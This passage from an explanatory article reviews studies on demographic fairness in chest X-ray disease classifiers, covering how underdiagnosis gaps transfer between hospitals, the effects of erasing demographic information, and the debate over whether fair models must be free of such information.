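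Fairer models were often worse in other ways. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. Some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when disease rates differ between groups. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR sample, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans show effusion. Suppose a model detects 80% of effusions and wrongly flags 20% of scans without effusion in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but 60% of the flagged scans from White patients show effusion, compared with 43% of those from Black patients. A doctor who reads every flag in the same way will therefore overestimate the risk for Black patients.

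The researchers then tested the models trained in Boston on five other collections: CheXpert, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models that detected disease well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. For effusion and age, the gap in Boston correlated almost perfectly with the gap elsewhere (0.98). For pneumothorax and the combination of race and sex, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

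A model can become unfair at a new hospital because its performance drops more for one group than for another. One model trained on CheXpert underdiagnosed women and men at nearly the same rate on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than on CheXpert, leaving a gap of about 3 points between them.

A correction that works at one hospital can also cause errors at another. Model Q in the toy example added 0.5 to women's scores, which cancelled an error in the other feature. If that error doesn't exist at the next hospital, women's scores there will be 0.5 too high. A model whose features contain no information about sex can't make this correction, so it would be unfair at the first hospital but not at the second.

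This may be why low encoding was a useful guide to choosing a model. The researchers imagined a developer who has data only from Boston and must pick a model for use elsewhere. They limited the choice to models with an AUC close to the best, tried eight ways of choosing among them, and compared each pick with the fairest model at the new site. Picking the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps on average than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN did best.

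The advantage is an average over 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute. Its size matters more than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴, which is too small to come from a rank test on 42 results per method. The researchers apparently applied the test to 1,000 random resamples of the results, and adding resamples makes the p-value smaller without adding evidence.

Most of the 42 combinations concern age or sex. Only CheXpert, among the five external collections, records race, so at most eight combinations involve race, including those that combine it with sex. The result is better evidence about age and sex than about race, and it doesn't cover ethnicity as a separate attribute.

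### Removing the information from features and images

DANN changes the whole network during training, so a smaller gap could have several causes. Erasure after training is a more specific test because the backbone stays the same. Askari and Golnari took CheXpert features from frozen foundation models and used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together. They trained small neural networks to detect disease from the original and the erased features, with three random divisions of the patients. These are the differences in underdiagnosis rate, in percentage points:

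| Groups compared | BiomedCLIP: before / after | RAD-DINO: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 vs 60–80 | 16.7 / 5.4 | 13.6 / 10.1 |
| 40–60 vs 60–80 | 8.6 / 3.5 | 6.9 / 5.1 |
| Black vs White | 9.5 / 4.4 | 10.6 / 9.6 |

With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients under 40 fell by two thirds and fell in all three repetitions. The overall AUC dropped by about 0.02. The change in the gap between Black and White patients is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero. With RAD-DINO, that gap hardly changed.

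The two models may differ because erasure left different amounts of information in their features. LEACE blocks linear classifiers, but these disease classifiers were nonlinear. After erasure, a nonlinear probe still predicted age from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.56 for BiomedCLIP. For sex, RAD-DINO's AUC barely changed, from 0.998 before erasure to 0.994 after.

Strong encoding does not always come with unequal errors. Both models encoded sex more strongly than age or race, yet the gap in underdiagnosis between women and men was close to zero before and after erasure.

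The age gaps could have shrunk even if the original classifiers didn't use age as a shortcut. Younger patients in CheXpert more often have no finding, and LEACE makes the average features of all age groups equal. That tends to lower younger patients' "no finding" scores whether or not a classifier relied on age, as He and colleagues' proof implies. BiomedCLIP's results for patients aged 80 and over fit this explanation. Their underdiagnosis rate started 2.7 points below that of the 60–80 group and ended 3.5 points above it. A gap can also shrink because the model misses more disease in the group that was better off, so a hospital would need to check each group's rate as well as the difference.

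Erasure didn't improve privacy. Askari and Golnari tested whether an attacker could work out which patients were in the training data, and the attack succeeded about as often after erasure as before.

Another approach is to remove cues from the image before training. Besides cropping images to the lungs, Sutariya and Petersen tested two other methods in March 2026. Masking blacks out everything outside the lungs and a margin around them, and CLAHE evens out the contrast within small areas of the image. They trained disease models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert:

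| Preprocessing | Race AUC from features | Disease AUC | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.071 |

The amount of racial information encoded and the difference between groups don't change together. Masking reduced the racial information most but didn't change the difference between groups, and CLAHE slightly reduced that difference without changing the racial information. Cropping looks best, but on MIMIC-CXR it gave the largest difference between groups (0.035, compared with 0.033 without preprocessing), and no method changed the race AUC there by more than 0.01.

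The researchers give no margins of error for these group differences, which are small enough that they could be due to chance. They compared AUCs rather than error rates, so the results don't show whether cropping would reduce underdiagnosis, which depends on the cut-off for a positive result.

### Does a fair model have to be free of demographic information?

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing information about patients' sex and ethnicity from a model doesn't help, and that removing it completely can make the model less fair.

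They start with features from which nobody can predict the group better than chance. The features must then have the same distribution in every group, and so must anything the model calculates from them. The model therefore has to flag the same share of patients in each group, even if one group is ill more often. Call that share r. In a group where a share p of patients is ill, the model must be wrong about at least |r − p| of them, so the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

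error₁ + error₂ ≥ |r − p₁| + |r − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

If a model's output must contain no information about race, the model has to flag the same share of scans in each group. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion appears in 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans, so under this requirement the two groups' error rates add up to at least 11 percentage points. If the model flags 27% of both groups, at least 11% of all Black patients' scans will be false alarms. If it flags 16%, it will miss effusion in at least 11% of all White patients' scans. Even a perfect detector would fail the requirement, because it would flag a larger share of White patients' scans.

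A weaker requirement, which CDANN aims to meet, avoids this problem. The features need to have the same distribution in both groups only among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones. The model then has equal error rates across groups and can still reflect the difference in prevalence. Petersen and colleagues object that a single label covers many degrees of illness. Suppose most ill patients in one group have large effusions and most in the other have small ones. To give both groups the same distribution, the backbone has to represent a small effusion in the second group like a large one in the first. Two patients with the same lungs would then get different features because of their group. Also, if breast or fat tissue makes disease harder to see in one group, a good model should be less confident about those patients, but this requirement would prevent that.

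Even if a model's features have the same distribution across groups in the developer's data, they may still reveal a patient's group at a hospital with different patients.

Petersen and colleagues also consider requiring that a prediction stay the same when only the patient's sex changes, which is closer to what people usually mean by fair treatment. But "only" is hard to define, because a male version of a woman's X-ray could differ in torso shape, tissue and organ size. Changing all of these leads back to the problems above, while changing only some requires a reliable account of how sex affects each part of the image. The researchers knew of no medical imaging study that had tried this.

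They even see a possible benefit in encoding. A model that learns from the image, rather than receiving the patient's category as an input, doesn't need coarse labels such as "Black" or "female". It could pick up only the physical differences that matter for the diagnosis, and measure them on a continuous scale, which might suit people who don't fit the categories. They acknowledge that this picture is idealised.

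*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* provides the best reply to the view that encoding is harmless or useful. On average, choosing the models that encoded the least demographic information made errors more equal at new hospitals, which shouldn't happen if that view were right. The models also had to meet a minimum AUC, which rules out the explanation that they were fairer only because they performed poorly for everyone.

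The two positions are largely compatible. Petersen and colleagues' proofs concern complete removal, and the researchers accept that methods which discourage a model from encoding a group "unnecessarily strongly" may help. The fairer models in the other study still encoded some demographic information, though less of it.

They still lead to different advice. Petersen and colleagues recommend measuring errors in each group directly, and improving the results by balancing the training, adding data from the groups with the worst results and checking for biased labels. A hospital with enough labelled scans of its own patients can do this and has little need to know what the features encode. A developer without data from the hospitals that will use the model can't measure the errors there, so probing the features is one of the few ways to get a warning.
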